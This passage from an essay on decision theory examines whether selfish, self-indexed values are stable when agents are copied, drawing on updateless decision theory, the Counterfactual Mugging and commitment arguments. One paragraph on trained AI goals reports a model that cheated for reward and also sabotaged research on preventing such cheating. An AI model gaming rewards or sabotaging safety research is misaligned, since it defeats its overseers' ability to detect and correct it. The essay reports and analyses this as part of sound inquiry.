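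This explains well how a baby could be selfish without knowing anything about herself. It also helps with the Counterfactual Mugging, since a person can care about what happens to her in both the heads and tails worlds. But copying a person is like copying the number to another computer. Each woman's goals now point to herself, and the chooser takes the 1 unit.

| Design | Chooser in the copying example | After tails in the Counterfactual Mugging |
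|---|---|---|
| Perception | Takes 1 unit for herself | Refuses |
| Narrowing | Takes 1 unit for herself | Refuses |
| Description that fits both copies | Gives 2 units to the other | Pays, if she still counts the heads world |
| Pointer to oneself | Takes 1 unit for herself | Pays, if she still counts the heads world |

### Values over whole worlds

Updateless decision theory, which Dai had proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), avoids both conflicts. Dai treats the agent as an algorithm, S. It receives a string X, which contains all her memories and everything she perceives, and returns a decision Y. The worlds she cares about are programs that run S as one of their parts. Her values are a function U of how all these programs run, where E₁ is the history of the first program, E₂ the history of the second, and so on. She works out how the programs would probably run if S returned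 Y when given X, and chooses the Y with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) U(E₁, E₂, …).

The agent never uses X to rule out a world. In the Counterfactual Mugging, her response to "tails" also affects what happens in the heads world, because Omega's prediction depends on it. Dai supposes that she starts with $100. If she pays, she ends with nothing after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If she refuses, she ends with $100 either way.

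Dai shows that an agent who never rules out worlds can still learn. Suppose someone draws balls without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and she scores better the more accurate she is. Her answer after two red balls affects her score only in the cases where the first two balls are red. The third ball is also red in 3/8 of those cases, so her best answer is 3/8, which is also what she would say if she updated her beliefs in the ordinary way.

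The function U has no place for the word "I", so copies of an updateless agent all have the same values. They don't have to value all copies equally, however. Suppose they add up the pleasure of the chooser, a, and the other woman, b, with weights w_a and w_b. The options in the copying example are then worth

w_a and 2w_b.

If the weights are equal, a gives away the 2 units. If w_a is more than twice w_b, she takes the 1 unit, and b agrees that she should. Stability requires only that the weights don't change when a woman finds out who she is. McFadzean's theorem would also rule out unequal weights for interchangeable copies. But even with unequal weights, these agents aren't selfish in the ordinary sense, since b cares more about a than about herself.

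In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai says that updateless decision theory "solves" the problem only by assuming that agents have no indexical values, whereas humans seem to have them. To bring selfishness back, *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* (2018) suggests giving an updateless agent a prior over different kinds of selfishness and letting it learn. This could make a form of selfishness stable, but someone still has to choose the prior.

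### Freezing or rewinding

An agent whose values narrow as she makes observations will freeze them if she can rewrite herself, because keeping her current values best serves what she cares about now. Dai points out that humans don't have to judge by their current values. A person might decide that it was a mistake to let observations change her values, and rewind them. If she rewound them to before her first observation, she would care about everyone and no longer be selfish.

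The effect of freezing values depends on when the agent does it. If the woman in Dai's example freezes her values the day before the copying, each successor will care about both of them. If the two women freeze theirs an hour after learning who gets to choose, each will care only about herself, and those values will be stable too. So the instability of selfish values before copying doesn't show that a reflective agent must end up impartial. She may just as well keep whatever loyalties she had when she first learned how to freeze them.

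Dai later raised a similar puzzle in the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. Suppose someone decides that if she ever becomes convinced of updateless decision theory, she will apply it using the beliefs she has today. Once convinced, she could ask why she shouldn't use the beliefs she had at 15 instead. She would have made the same resolution at 15 if she had known about the theory, and it is a historical accident that she didn't. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have that power over them.

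Developers train current AI models instead of writing down a utility function for them, so whether the models' goals are indexical is partly an empirical question. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a classic reward-seeker as a model that wants high reward on the current episode, a single attempt at a training task. Training that scores each episode separately would presumably favour an instance that took the 1 unit for itself. Alex Meinke, however, doubts in a forum comment that trained models' goals will be indexical. One model that had learned to cheat for reward also sabotaged research on preventing such cheating, which Meinke interprets as an attempt to make reward easier for future instances to get. Meinke calls this mild evidence, and adds that models which delegate parts of a task to copies of themselves have an incentive to identify with those copies. It may not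 even be clear what would count as selfish for a model, since *The Artificial Self* argues that one can coherently draw the boundary of an AI's identity around the instance, the model or the persona.

### Whether updating is to blame

One reply to Dai is that the instability comes from updating on evidence, not from selfishness. Suppose Omega deals in paperclips instead of dollars and visits someone who cares only about how many paperclips exist. If she updates in the ordinary way, she will refuse to hand over 100 paperclips after tails, although a policy of handing them over had an expected value of 4,950 paperclips before the toss. She too would have wanted to rewrite herself beforehand to follow that policy, even though her values aren't indexical.

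This reply is correct about the Counterfactual Mugging, which is a problem for anyone who updates, whatever she values. It doesn't work for the copying example. If the paperclip maker must choose between 1 paperclip in her own room and 2 in her copy's room, she wants the 2 both before and after the copying. The egoist changes her mind after the copying because she has learned which woman she is.

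The egoist could avoid this by refusing to let that information affect her choices. She would keep giving each woman's life a weight of ½, as she did before the copying, and so would give away the 2 units. But she would then have to treat the other woman's good as equal to her own in every later choice, even decades after their lives had diverged. She might still put herself and her copies ahead of strangers, but she would no longer put herself ahead of her copies, which is the kind of selfishness in question.

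### Whether the copies could bargain

In the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, compares the conflict between copies to hyperbolic discounting, a kind of impatience that makes people reverse their plans. Suppose someone values a future pleasure by dividing its size by one plus the number of days she has to wait. She can have 2 units in 10 days or 3 units in 11 days. Today these are worth 2/11 (about 0.18) and 3/12 (0.25), so she plans to wait for the 3 units. On the tenth day, the 2 units are worth 2 and the 3 units only 1.5, so she takes the 2 units instead.

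Kosoy thinks humans may really have values like these, but that a rational agent should be able to settle such disagreements by negotiating with her other selves, or prevent them by committing in advance. She says it always makes sense to commit to caring about one's copies, and that not doing so is irrational.

If the woman in Dai's example makes this commitment, she gives up her selfish values towards her copies, which is what Dai predicts she will want to do. Bargaining after the copying would let the two women stay selfish, but the chooser has no reason to make a deal unless the other woman can repay her. If the other woman can pass back 1.5 of her 2 units, the chooser gets 1.5 instead of 1, and the other woman keeps 0.5 instead of getting nothing. Even then, the other woman receives her 2 units first and has a selfish reason to keep them, so the women also need a way to enforce the agreement.

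### Whether one might want to stay selfish

An agent could also refuse to change because she values being the kind of agent she is. Dai mentions that people might keep an "irrational" way of making decisions because they don't want to become too alien. In the copying example, the pill is worth half a unit of pleasure to the egoist, so she won't take it if keeping her successors selfish is worth more to her than that.

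This makes her refusal consistent, but it adds a value to the one she started with. If she cared only about how much pleasure her successors would have, she would want the chooser to be generous. Her wish that each successor should put herself first concerns what sort of people they will be, not how well their lives will go. It is still a recognisable wish, since a mother of twins may want each to live her own life even if she knows the family would be happier overall if one devoted herself to the other.

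### Whether instability is a defect

The most direct reply is that it can be worth getting rid of a value in advance even if acting on it later is not a mistake. Anthony DiGiovanni defends this position in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), mainly in connection with Sleeping Beauty's bets. DiGiovanni thinks that anyone who can commit to a policy before the Counterfactual Mugging should commit to paying. But someone who first hears of the deal after the coin has landed tails should refuse, because the heads world "simply doesn't exist". DiGiovanni cites Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality", the view that what a person ought to do depends on her present state of mind and not on what she used to think. Applied to copies, this means the egoist should take the pill if someone offers it to her. If nobody does, the woman who gets to choose makes no mistake in taking her 1 unit.

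DiGiovanni can agree that you should pay in a variant of the Mugging that may seem to refute this view. In the variant, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and afterwards gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid after the other result. People who always pay end up with $9,900 and people who always refuse end up with nothing, whichever way the coin lands. DiGiovanni accepts evidential decision theory, and your paying after tails is good evidence that you would have paid after heads. It is therefore good evidence that you will get the $10,000 in the actual world, which gives you a reason to pay even if you don't care about anyone in a world that doesn't exist.

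Dai objected in the comments that agents who can rewrite themselves will often remove their indexical values, so most moments in agents' lives will probably belong to agents without them. It would be strange, Dai argued, for almost nobody to have these values if it were correct to have them. DiGiovanni answered that those agents act as they do because their predecessors bound them, and that he has no such predecessor. This answer seems right, because the binding explains the agents' behavior but doesn't show that an unbound agent is wrong to act on indexical values.

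*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the updateless recommendations but justifies them as a way of cooperating with one's past self, rather than as part of a theory of rational choice. A chooser who gives away the 2 units is doing what her past self would have asked. Many people feel somewhat bound by their earlier wishes, as they do by promises, and may find this persuasive. But a thoroughly selfish chooser would gain nothing from giving the units away, because the copying is already over.
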